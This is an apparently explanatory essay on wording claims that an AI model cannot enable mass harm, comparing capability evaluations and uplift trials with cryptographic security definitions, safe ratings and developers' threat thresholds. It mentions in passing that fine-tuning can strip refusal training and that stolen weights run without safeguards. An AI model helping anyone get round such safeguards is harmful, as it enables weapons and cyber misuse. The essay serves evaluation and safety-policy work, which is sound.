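# Defining Dangerous AI Capability Relative to Attackers with Bounded Resources

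## What it means to say a model cannot enable a harm

Before releasing a new AI model, large developers test whether it could help someone cause mass harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks. Government institutes and outside specialists run similar tests. The public usually gets only a short verdict that the model gives no meaningful help with the harm, or that it stays below some stated level of danger. Companies use these verdicts to decide, among other things, how heavily to guard a model and whether to let anyone download it. But how much a model helps a person depends on what that person already knows, how much money and computing power they have, how they reach the model and how long they keep trying. Cryptographers face a similar problem, and they call a system secure only against an attacker whose resources they have stated. It is an open question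 whether claims about dangerous AI capability should follow the same rule.

Anthropic released the large language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, along with a report of its test results, the *System Card* (2026). In the report, the company judged that the model did not cross its next danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but warned that clearly ruling out this threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Anthropic designs a rule-out test so that a poor score lets it conclude that the model lacks the capability in question. A good score leaves open whether the model has that capability. Opus 4.6 did so well on the automated biology tests that Anthropic turned to experts' opinions and trials with human participants.

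A claim that a model cannot enable a harm depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic's lower threshold concerned individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and its upper threshold concerned state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Opus 4.6 reached the scores Anthropic had set on all but one of the tests for the lower threshold, and the company released the model with the protections it prescribes for that level. Anthropic ruled out dangerous capability only for the state programmes. Someone told simply that Anthropic had ruled out dangerous biological capability would probably picture a lone terrorist, whom the finding did not cover.

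Later models have confirmed the warning. In June 2026 Anthropic still judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than before. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. The company reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision but asked what higher score would have reversed it.

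### Lacking an ability and withholding it

The word "cannot" is ambiguous in a second way. A model may lack the ability to help, or it may have the ability while safeguards withhold it. Safeguards are measures such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. Clymer et al.'s *Safety Cases* (2024) draws this distinction. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, and the paper categorizes the arguments a developer might use in one. It illustrates the distinction with a robber who will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, who needs no guarding, or may be in jail, in which case the diamond is safe only as long as the jail holds.

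Anthropic now sells a single model under two names, and only the safeguards differ. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the arrangement in June. Anyone may use Fable, which hands questions on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Mythos is for a small group of approved users and has some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, confirms that the two share identical weights, the trained parameters that determine what a model can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the arrangement in November. If Mythos can help with a dangerous experiment and Fable cannot, the difference is due to Fable's safeguards.

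In its September system card, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training with known chemical and biological weapons. It considers the catastrophic risk low but not negligible with its safeguards in place, including classifiers that check conversations in real time, controls on who gets exemptions, and security against theft of the weights. For novel weapons, Anthropic instead relies on the model's lack of ability, judging that it cannot replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

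These claims need different evidence. To show that a model lacks an ability, Clymer and colleagues would have testers first list the ways an attacker could use the model with every restriction removed. The testers then devise safer "proxy tasks" that an attacker would have to be able to do to succeed in any of those ways, and show that the model fails them even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. The developer must also argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do, that the model will not acquire the ability later, and that the testers are about as resourceful as real attackers. To show that safeguards hold, testers leave them on and try to bypass them. The developer must also keep the weights secure, since a thief could run the model without the safeguards. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),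 capability tests likewise establish whether a model needs safeguards, and testers then attack the safeguards to establish whether they suffice.

A refusal is a success in a test of safeguards, but it spoils the measurement in a test of ability. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on "helpful-only" versions of Opus 4.6, from which it had removed the training to refuse, and reported the best score that any version achieved.

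A model's inability to enable a harm is easy to confuse with its refusal to do so. One example argument in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) claims that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" and supports this with training that makes the system refuse. But the Google DeepMind paper cites experiments in which fine-tuning easily removed such training, so the evidence covers only people who are unable or unwilling to modify the model.

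Some models fall between lacking a dangerous ability and withholding it. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or to erase it afterwards. Google DeepMind's standard for complete success is that restoring the ability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. This sensible standard makes the difference between lacking and withholding an ability a matter of price. If restoring an ability costs a few hundred dollars, the model lacks it only for casual users, because almost anyone else could restore it.

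*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin by arguing that their models could not enable a harm, and would have to move to other arguments as models improved. Anthropic has already done so for known weapons. Both kinds of argument depend on who the attacker is. Clymer and colleagues point out that even for a claim of inability, a developer who wants to show that its testers match malicious users must first work out who those users might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are.

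### How much help, compared with what

Evaluators call the help a model gives *uplift*, meaning the increase in an actor's chance of success with the model compared with the same actor's chance without it. Uplift therefore depends on the actor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing some harmful project from zero to 1 per cent, a trained team's from 20 to 35 per cent, and a state laboratory's from 90 to 91 per cent. The uplift is 15 percentage points for the team but only 1 for the novice and the laboratory. The novice gains little because the model's help is rarely enough for it to succeed, while the laboratory gains little because it would probably succeed without the model.

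In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate. Actors start with part of the ladder built from their money, skill, materials and staff, and a model adds rungs. Harm becomes feasible only for those who reach the gate. A model may therefore add many rungs for a novice who still ends up far below the gate, while adding the one rung that a laboratory needed to reach it.

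*Marginal risk*, a related idea, is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. It depends heavily on the date of comparison. Anthropic measured Opus 4.6's help to people with basic training against the tools available in 2023. The same help would have looked smaller against everything available in February 2026, including other companies' models. Both baselines are valid, since the 2023 one shows how much AI as a whole has changed the risk and the 2026 one shows how much this release changes it.

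Companies apply these ideas by setting danger thresholds in their safety policies. A threshold is a level of capability at which a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. Companies promise to add safeguards to a model that reaches one, or not to release it publicly. Some policies describe the person who might cause the harm in detail, including their education and budget, while others don't describe them at all.

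Measured uplift also depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, more computation or further training. Google DeepMind's paper cites work that raised scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks up to twentyfold, partly by giving the model tools and having it reason in steps. On one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 more than doubled its result when it ran with experimental supporting software. Further improvement is always possible, so testers need some reason to stop. Google DeepMind's paper proposes matching the effort a motivated bad actor would make, which testers can do only if they have decided which bad actor they mean. The paper acknowledges that the right amount of effort is still an open question.

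### Three kinds of test and the attackers they stand for

Automated tests give the model questions or tasks and score its output without a human user. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Human experts average about 22 per cent on its hardest version, and Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent. Other tests give the model software tools and a multi-step task. Both kinds are easy to repeat and to compare across models. A question-and-answer test represents an attacker who lacks knowledge but could act on it once supplied, while a test of autonomous work represents one who provides only the instruction and the money to run the model. The number of attempts allowed is also an assumption about the attacker. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of one set of hacking exercises when it had 30 tries at each, and 66 per cent of another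 set with a single try. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, asks whether five tries or a hundred better match the time and money of a real attacker, which test scores cannot determine.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. (The term also covers attempts to break safeguards, which is a different exercise.) For Opus 4.6, Anthropic brought in more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, who probed the model on every stage of a biological attack, from first idea to dissemination. They found it useful for speeding up and broadening research but not consistently capable of original insight. This result applies to an attacker with the panel's training, patience and imagination, and does not carry over directly to anyone else. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos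 5.1, it noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward. An expert may therefore find a model unimpressive and still get more out of it than a novice would. But an expert may also gain little because the model mostly repeats what experts already know, which is the knowledge a novice lacks.

Human uplift trials come closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers give one group access to the model, give a similar group only the internet, and compare their work. In one trial of Opus 4.6, twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. The people recruited, the hours allowed and the tools given to the control group define the attacker in such a trial. Small changes in these conditions can make results harder to compare.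 In another of Anthropic's trials, on a virology protocol, participants had three days with Opus 4.6, but in earlier rounds they had four days with Opus 4.5 and two with Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledged that this might account for some of the differences between the models. Most trials also test only written plans, because of ethics and cost, so they provide little evidence about an attacker whose main difficulty is the laboratory work.

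### Whether the attacker needs a name

Zhang complains that developers routinely leave these assumptions unstated, then aspire to "realistic" testing without specifying whose circumstances the tests should reflect. The remedy would be to state the assumptions. A claim is *indexed* if it specifies the attacker it covers: their compute, money, expertise, access to the model and time. Does a claim that a model cannot enable a harm have a definite meaning without such an index, and what would be the drawbacks of adding one?

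Many people who have to act on these claims, such as a minister or chief executive deciding whether to release a model, will be unsympathetic. To them, "safe against attackers of this skill with this budget" can sound evasive. They are right to worry that whoever defines the attacker can choose a weak one, while the public remains exposed to stronger ones. This worry is greatest for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer cannot choose the users or recall the model.

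For weak models, it was enough to say "safe" without naming an attacker. Clymer and colleagues mention GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though even there they want a wide safety margin in case later techniques get more out of it. The choice of attacker hardly matters for a model that weak. But Anthropic has said that its margin for ruling out the next biological threshold is narrowing, and when the margin is narrow, the choice of attacker can decide whether a model is judged safe. An unqualified "safe" must then mean either safe against everyone or safe against some attacker the listener has to guess. Tests do not support a claim of safety against everyone. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is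 safe.

A developer has to know something about attackers to define one usefully. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it admitted that its understanding of attackers was limited, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. A developer in that position may describe the wrong attacker in great detail, and the resulting precise claim could reassure people more than a vague one would.

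## How cryptography ties a security claim to a bounded attacker

When cryptographers call an encryption scheme secure, they mean that an attacker with limited resources has almost no chance of winning a particular game against it. The game's rules specify what the attacker may do and what counts as a break.

### The game

One such game, for encryption with a shared secret key, comes from Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, a paper they first presented in 1997. It runs as follows:

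1. *Setup.* A referee picks a secret key at random and tosses a coin whose two sides read "left" and "right". The attacker sees neither the key nor the result.
2. *Questions.* The attacker submits a pair of messages of equal length. The referee encrypts the left or the right one, according to the toss, and hands back the encrypted text. The attacker may study it before choosing the next pair. The same toss applies to every pair.
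3. *Guess.* The attacker stops and names the side of the coin. A correct answer wins.

Cryptographers call the referee in the second step an *oracle*, because the attacker sees its answers but not its workings. Anyone can win half the time by guessing, so what matters is the attacker's *advantage*:

advantage = Pr(answers "right" if the coin shows right) − Pr(answers "right" if the coin shows left)

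An attacker who only guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who always wins has an advantage of 1. If an attacker answers "right" 60 per cent of the time when that is correct and 50 per cent of the time when it is not, its advantage is 0.1 and it wins 55 per cent of games.

The game favors the attacker, who chooses the messages and needs only to tell two of them apart. A scheme that passes this test hides practically everything about a message except its length. The game also exposes flaws quickly. For example, if a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can win every time by submitting two pairs of messages. They first submit "north" and "north" to learn what "north" looks like in encrypted form, then submit "north" and "south" and check whether the same text comes back.

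The number of questions an attacker may ask can matter more than their computing power. A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length. If the attacker may ask only one question, even unlimited computing power gives them no advantage. If the user encrypts a second message with the same key, the attack just described works with almost no computing.

A stricter version of the game also lets the attacker request the decryption of any encrypted text except those the referee produced. Bellare and colleagues proved limits on the attacker's advantage in the ordinary game for three common ways of encrypting long messages, but simple attacks defeat all three in the stricter version.

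### What the definition claims

A scheme is *(t, q, ε)-secure* if no attacker who runs for time at most t and asks at most q questions has an advantage above ε in the game.

The words "no attacker" are important because the definition limits attackers' resources but not their methods, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. If a team of experts attacks a scheme for a year and fails, they have learned only that one attacker failed. The definition requires a claim about the best possible attacker within the limits, which no number of failed attempts can directly establish.

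Earlier work often ignored q, since an attacker can't ask more questions than they have time for. Bellare and colleagues counted it separately because attackers usually find it harder to obtain genuine encrypted messages than to run their own computers. For CBC, a method that chains the blocks of a message together, their limit on the attacker's advantage includes a term of roughly n²/2ˡ, where n is the number of blocks encrypted under one key and l is the length of a block in bits. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), long the US government's standard cipher, has 64-bit blocks. After 2³² blocks, about 34 gigabytes, the term reaches 1 and the limit no longer guarantees any security, even against an attacker with a slow computer. Their paper also gives an attack that nearly matches the limit, so the loss of security is real. For a cipher with 128-bit blocks, the term after the same number of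 blocks is only 2⁻⁶⁴.

### Key search and the attacker's budget

An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can try one key after another until one fits, which on average means trying half the keys. DES keys have 56 bits, which gives about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. At a billion keys a second, the search takes about 1.1 years on average. At a trillion keys a second, it takes about 10 hours. For a 128-bit key, the search would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years at the faster rate.

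In one hour, the faster machine can try 5 per cent of all 56-bit keys. In the definition's terms, an attacker with that machine and one hour has at least about a 5 per cent chance of success against any cipher with 56-bit keys. In a year, the machine can try only about one part in 10¹⁹ of the 128-bit keys. But key search sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, since there may be a faster method.

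In the mid-1990s, US export rules generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and five colleagues, 1996) examined which attackers such keys would stop. It listed attackers by budget and estimated how long each would take to find a key. Some would use ready-made programmable chips, and richer ones could commission custom chips.

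| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | Tiny | Spare computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Lone hacker | $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 |
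| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
| Big company | $10 million | Programmable chips | 0.7 seconds | 13 hours | 70 |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

The hacker with a $400 chip would have needed 38 years to break a 56-bit key, while the intelligence agency would have needed 12 seconds. Whether such a key was secure therefore depended on the attacker's budget. A larger budget also lowered the cost of breaking each key, from about $5,000 with programmable chips to $38 with custom ones, so a rich attacker could afford to go after less valuable secrets.

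Blaze and colleagues distinguished between attackers but recommended a single key length for all users. Strong encryption costs hardly more than weak encryption, so there was little reason to choose keys that would protect only against the hacker or the small business. With 75-bit keys, even the agency would need 70 days and about $19 million to recover each key. Assuming that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, they added about 14 bits to keep data safe for 20 years and recommended a minimum of 90 bits.

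According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a computer on which it had spent less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The computer tested 92 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken about four and a half days, which falls between the 1996 report's estimates of 19 days and 3 hours for a $300,000 budget. This suggests that estimates of an attacker's computing costs can be accurate enough to plan with.

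Other costs are harder to estimate. The 1996 figures assume that the cipher has no shortcut, so an attacker can break it only by trying every key. According to the report, cryptographers consider this assumption rash, and many would double the key length or more. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* objects to starting from attackers, because an organisation can rarely identify them and has even more trouble gauging their power. It instead assumes that DES was good enough for business until 1982 and extrapolates from the effort needed to break it. This approach still relies on a budget, but bases it on a level of protection that people had accepted as adequate in the past.

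### Why anyone believes a claim about every attacker

Much of the theory of encryption before the 1997 paper was *asymptotic*. An asymptotic definition describes what happens as a security parameter, such as the key length, grows. The scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the parameter has an advantage that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. This separates schemes that can be made strong from those that can't. But *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it guarantees only that some large enough parameter exists, without identifying it. An engineer therefore can't use it to choose a key length. *Concrete* security, the approach behind the (t, q, ε) definition, gives the attacker's best chance as an explicit function of the resources they use.

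These numbers still need to be justified. Cryptographers usually begin with a *hardness assumption*, a conjecture that nobody can solve some well-studied problem with the resources in question. RSA encryption, for example, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product seems to be extremely hard. For a cipher such as AES, the successor to DES, cryptographers assume that no attacker with those resources can tell its output from a random scrambling of the input. The evidence for these assumptions is that many capable people have tried for years to solve the problems and failed.

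A *reduction* extends this confidence to a more complicated scheme. It is a proof that gives a method for turning any attack that breaks the scheme into a solution to the hard problem. *Concrete Security Against Adversaries with Quantum Superposition Access* (Mossayebi and Schack, 2016) gives an example. Suppose an attacker gains an advantage of 0.02 against scheme X in 10,000 seconds with a billion questions. A reduction might turn this attacker into one that gains at least 0.01 against scheme Y in the same time and with as many questions. If people are confident that no such attacker against Y exists, they can be equally confident that no attacker gains 0.02 against X within those limits.

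A reduction can lose much of an attacker's advantage. In one of Mossayebi and Schack's theorems, the loss grows with the number of questions. At a billion questions, an advantage of 0.02 against their scheme implies an advantage of only about 10⁻¹¹ against the underlying function. Ruling out the larger advantage therefore requires assuming that no attacker can achieve even the smaller one. An asymptotic proof would ignore this loss.

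*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) works through an example with AES-CBC-MAC, which uses AES to attach a tag to a message so that the recipient can detect tampering. The desired claim is that an attacker with 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ message blocks has at most a 2⁻²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of breaking it. The argument assumes that the same resources yield an advantage of at most 2⁻²¹ against AES itself. A theorem adds a penalty for the number of blocks, here about 2⁻²⁷, and the total stays below 2⁻²⁰. This reduction lets analysts concentrate on AES. Without it, they would have to conjecture the security of each of the hundreds of protocols built on AES, and nobody could examine them all as closely.

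### What the attacker spent beforehand

The usual definition counts the time an attack takes to run but not the time someone spent finding or preparing it. Bernstein and Lange show that this can make a security figure badly misleading. Their clearest example is P-256, an elliptic curve widely used in public-key cryptography. The standard attack recovers a secret key in about 2¹²⁸ steps, but an attacker who already holds a suitable table of about 2⁸⁶ points on the curve needs only about 2⁸⁶ steps per key. The usual definition therefore gives P-256 86 bits of security, not the 128 cryptographers conjectured, because the set of all possible attackers includes one with the table built in.

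But preparing the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, some four trillion times as many as attacking a key directly. Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about. The phrase "no attacker" covers every attack that exists mathematically, including attacks that no one could ever find. Bernstein and Lange argue that a good definition has to include everything a real attacker could do and exclude what is plainly out of reach. Otherwise, past failed attacks are no reason to believe the claim. Among other changes, they recommend counting the hardware as well as the time, since a chip that holds an enormous table is enormously expensive. By that measure, the table brings no real benefit against P-256.

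Leaving out preparation makes P-256 look weaker than it is, but a figure for a single attack can also make a system look stronger than it is, because an attacker may spread the work over many targets. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, criticises the US standards agency NIST for treating AES with 128-bit keys and 256-bit elliptic curves as equally strong, when attacking keys in batches often takes much less computation than attacking them one at a time. Bernstein and Lange estimate that someone who attacks a million 128-bit AES keys together can recover them for about 2¹⁰⁸ steps each, a millionth of the work needed to recover one key on its own.

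### Ratings without a proof

Product testers also specify the attacker in their claims, but they have no reductions. The Common Criteria are an international standard under which laboratories certify the security of products such as smartcards. The accompanying manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), has evaluators estimate the *attack potential* that each attack requires, based on five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the product's design, window of opportunity (the access an attacker needs to the product), and equipment.

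Each factor earns points. In slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, elapsed time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months, and expertise from 0 for a layperson to 8 for several experts in different fields. According to the manual, attackers can substitute one factor for another. Suppose a layperson would need over six months to break a product, and a team of experts in different fields less than a week. With everything else equal, the slow route scores 19 and the fast one 9. The lower score matters, since an attacker could take the fast route.

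The resulting levels are called Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. The evaluator plays an attacker of the chosen level and tries to break in. At the lowest level, the evaluator looks up publicly known weaknesses. At higher levels, the evaluator searches research papers and works through the design methodically. A product may pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them takes an attacker above the chosen level. According to the Swedish agency FMV, an evaluation for Basic attackers wouldn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators also wouldn't usually notice the most demanding attacks, so the absence of such attacks from their findings is little evidence that none exist.

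The manual states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and equipment, but according to the manual, there is no good way to derive the probability of an attack from motivation except in extreme cases. The method remains in official use despite this imprecision. In February 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a new version of its smartcard guide, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*.

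To account for preparation, smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card, then add the two scores (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). The total describes the first attacker's effort fairly well. Once somebody publishes a working script, later attackers only have to repeat the attack, so a reader who sees only the total may overestimate the protection.

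Burglary ratings for safes are easier to understand. The classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) include TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-30. TL means an attack with tools alone, TRTL means one with torches and tools, and the number is the time in minutes. Testers attack only the door and front of a TL-15 safe, but they may attack the whole body of a TL-15X6. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers carry out the TL-15 test with a set list of tools, including drills up to half an inch wide. They succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches. The time limit counts only the minutes when a tool is in use. American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* adds that testers have the safe's drawings and engineering specifications.

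Fifteen minutes on this clock can therefore mean much longer in a real burglary. Safe and Vault Store, another dealer, points out that burglars stop and start, change tools and react to noise. Buyers don't need to know exactly how much longer, as long as the test ranks safes sensibly and they can match a safe's rank to what they are protecting. The Malaysian version of the European standard, Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), has an annex on safe grades and insurance ratings.

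### Which tradition is closer to AI

Tests of dangerous AI capability provide evidence much closer to that of the safe test than to that of a cryptographic proof. Skilled people with particular tools and limited time attempt a task, and evaluators draw conclusions about other people from the result. Nobody has a reduction showing that anyone who got dangerous help from a model could also solve some problem that experts believe is out of reach.

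The safe test is convincing largely because the testers have the drawings and the right tools and don't risk arrest, which puts them in a better position than most burglars. If they fail, a burglar with similar tools would probably fail too. AI evaluators often can't argue this way. For instance, the biologists in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4.6 had far less time than a state weapons programme would have. The safe test also has the advantage that a steel door doesn't change after it leaves the factory, whereas better prompts and software can get more out of a model long after its release.

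Cryptography is a better guide than the Common Criteria for wording a claim. A cryptographic claim specifies the attacker's time and access separately, along with the chance of success it allows. A Common Criteria level merges several resources into one score, so readers can't tell from the level alone whether the attacker is a novice with months to spare or a team of experts with a week. This difference matters for AI because a model that supplies expertise may help the novice far more than the team.

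Neither tradition gives AI developers the option that Blaze and colleagues had in 1996. Blaze and colleagues no longer had to choose which attackers to defend against, because a few more key bits protected everyone against the strongest attackers with almost no downside. An AI developer who guards against stronger attackers usually has to restrict ordinary users too, as Anthropic does with Fable.

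## Writing a misuse claim in the same form

A claim of (t, q, ε)-security caps the advantage of any attacker with at most t time and q questions. A claim about the misuse of an AI model can take the same form, though it needs more terms:

> As of date *D*, no attacker in class *A* who reaches model *M* through access mode *m* has more than an *ε* chance of achieving outcome *H*.

Here *A* is an *adversary class*, the set of attackers whose expertise, computing power, money and time stay within stated limits. The *access mode* is how they reach the model, such as through a hosted chat service, fine-tuning through a service, or possession of the weights.

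### Filling in the terms

The entry for the model should name a version, the tools attached to it and the safeguards left on. Fable and Mythos, for instance, share weights but would need separate claims. The claim also needs a date because, unlike a cryptographic claim, it covers only techniques that attackers could find or buy by then.

The outcome needs a success criterion clear enough that two judges would agree on whether an attacker had met it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study of how thieves might steal a model, counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the thief get closer to obtaining the weights, even if the thief never obtains them. Definitions also differ in how much harm they require. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Common Elements of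 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, cites a California law that sets the threshold for catastrophe at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model might enable harm that meets California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Expertise covers at least two things: knowledge of the harmful field and skill with AI models. A microbiologist whose only experience with AI is using a chatbot and a programmer who can retrain a model but has never worked in a laboratory are both experts, but they need different kinds of help.

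A budget should specify whether it includes what the attacker already owns. RAND points out that states build attack tools and reuse them, so another operation costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. A time limit should likewise specify whether it includes preparation.

The last term, ε, replaces "cannot" with a number. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, distinguish between whether a system can produce some harm even once and how well it does so. As an answer to the first question, "cannot" would mean that the chance of harm is exactly zero, which no test could show. Someone therefore has to decide how large a chance to tolerate, and that depends on how many people will try. RAND's estimates are for a single operation, and it warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many take place. It also reports that the leading cyber powers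 can run more than 100 of their standard operations a year. If each of 100 operations had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63 per cent.

### Absolute success and uplift

There are two ways to measure what an attacker can achieve. *Absolute success* is the best chance that any strategy open to the class offers when it has the model. *Uplift* subtracts the class's best chance without the model. If S(A, M) is the set of strategies open to class A with model M, and S(A, 0) the set open to it without the model:

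absolute success = max over s in S(A, M) of Pr(s achieves H)

uplift = max over s in S(A, M) of Pr(s achieves H) − max over s in S(A, 0) of Pr(s achieves H)

A strategy is "open to the class" only if members of the class could find it and carry it out. Otherwise the maximum would include strategies as unrealistic as the precomputed table against P-256. The formulas also assume that attackers make the best use of what they have. Since they can always ignore a useless model, uplift defined this way is never negative. Real people sometimes follow a model's bad advice, so a trial can still find that a model made its users perform worse.

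An attacker's absolute chance of success never falls as resources increase, because an attacker with more skill, money and time can do everything that a weaker attacker can. If a developer shows that experts have at most a 5 per cent chance of success with a model, the same limit applies to novices who have no advantage over those experts, so the developer does not need to test novices separately.

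Uplift does not necessarily rise with an attacker's resources, because the chance of success without the model also rises and may rise faster than the chance with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 9 per cent and an expert's from 60 to 63 per cent. The novice gains 8 percentage points and the expert gains 3. A developer could truthfully claim that the model gives experts no more than 5 points of uplift, but that would not show that novices are also under the limit, and in this example they exceed it.

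Cryptographic advantage is also a difference between two chances, but its baseline is the same for every attacker, because a novice and an intelligence agency have the same even odds of guessing correctly. The baseline for a harmful project is what the attacker could already do, which varies by attacker.

Putting novices and experts in the same class still leaves out the novices' gain of 8 points. The formula gives an uplift of only 3 points, because the experts have the best chance both with and without the model. A developer could instead claim that no individual in the class gains more than 5 points. That claim would cover everyone, but testing only the strongest attackers would no longer be enough to support it, because the largest gain might occur at any skill level from novice to expert. CSIS accordingly recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states, each with and without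 the model.

Absolute success has a different drawback, because it includes the chance of success that attackers already had without the model. In the example, a claim that experts have at most a 5 per cent chance would be false, but it would have been false before the model existed, and withholding the model would only lower their chance from 63 to 60 per cent. The measure is most useful for attackers who would almost certainly fail without the model, since for them it nearly equals uplift. A limit on absolute success also limits uplift, because an attacker's uplift cannot exceed their total chance of success. A developer who could show that even experts would almost always fail would therefore have shown that both absolute success and uplift are low for all weaker attackers.

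### How developers describe attackers

Zhang surveyed the safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of an attacker who might use a model for mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The table below draws on Zhang's survey and on the thresholds that METR collected in December 2025. It omits attackers whom a policy mentions only outside its thresholds.

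| Developer | Attacker in weapons thresholds | Attacker in cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Non-expert; expert | Talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute; expert |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled; medium-skilled; expert with a PhD | Low-skilled; low-to-medium-skilled; well-resourced expert |
| Amazon | Person without expertise in the subject | Moderately skilled, such as undergraduate level |
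| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced, highly skilled groups | None |
| Anthropic | Basic technical background; moderately resourced team with experts | None |
| OpenAI | Novice with a basic relevant background; expert | None |
| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resources | None |
| G42 | Introductory biology experience | None |
| xAI | None | None |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | No capability thresholds | No capability thresholds |

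In 2024, Magic, which develops coding models, gave the fullest description of an attacker. Its cyber threshold covers a case in which a "talented Computer Science undergrad" with three months and $1 million of compute has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could design a test around this description because it specifies skill, time and compute. It doesn't specify how the attacker gets access to the model, what counts as breaking infrastructure or how large a chance is substantial.

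Magic's threshold for the undergraduate is based on absolute success, while its threshold for an expert is whether the model makes it at least ten times cheaper to break critical infrastructure or find new software vulnerabilities. Measuring cost can capture help that a difference in the probability of success misses. An expert who would have succeeded anyway is no more likely to succeed with the model, but could now attack ten targets on the budget previously needed for one.

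By contrast, Microsoft refers to "a well-resourced and expert actor" and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors". Neither specifies a sum of money, so two evaluators could follow the same policy and allow very different budgets. xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, sets a numerical threshold but doesn't specify an attacker. It requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test. This measures how often the model refuses, and a low answer rate may mean little against someone who knows how to get round refusals.

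Developers' wording also implies different values of ε, which can matter as much as their choice of attacker. Amazon's weapons threshold requires that a non-expert be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that gave a non-expert a one-in-five chance of doing so would arguably stay below that threshold, but one in five is surely a "substantial chance" in Magic's sense.

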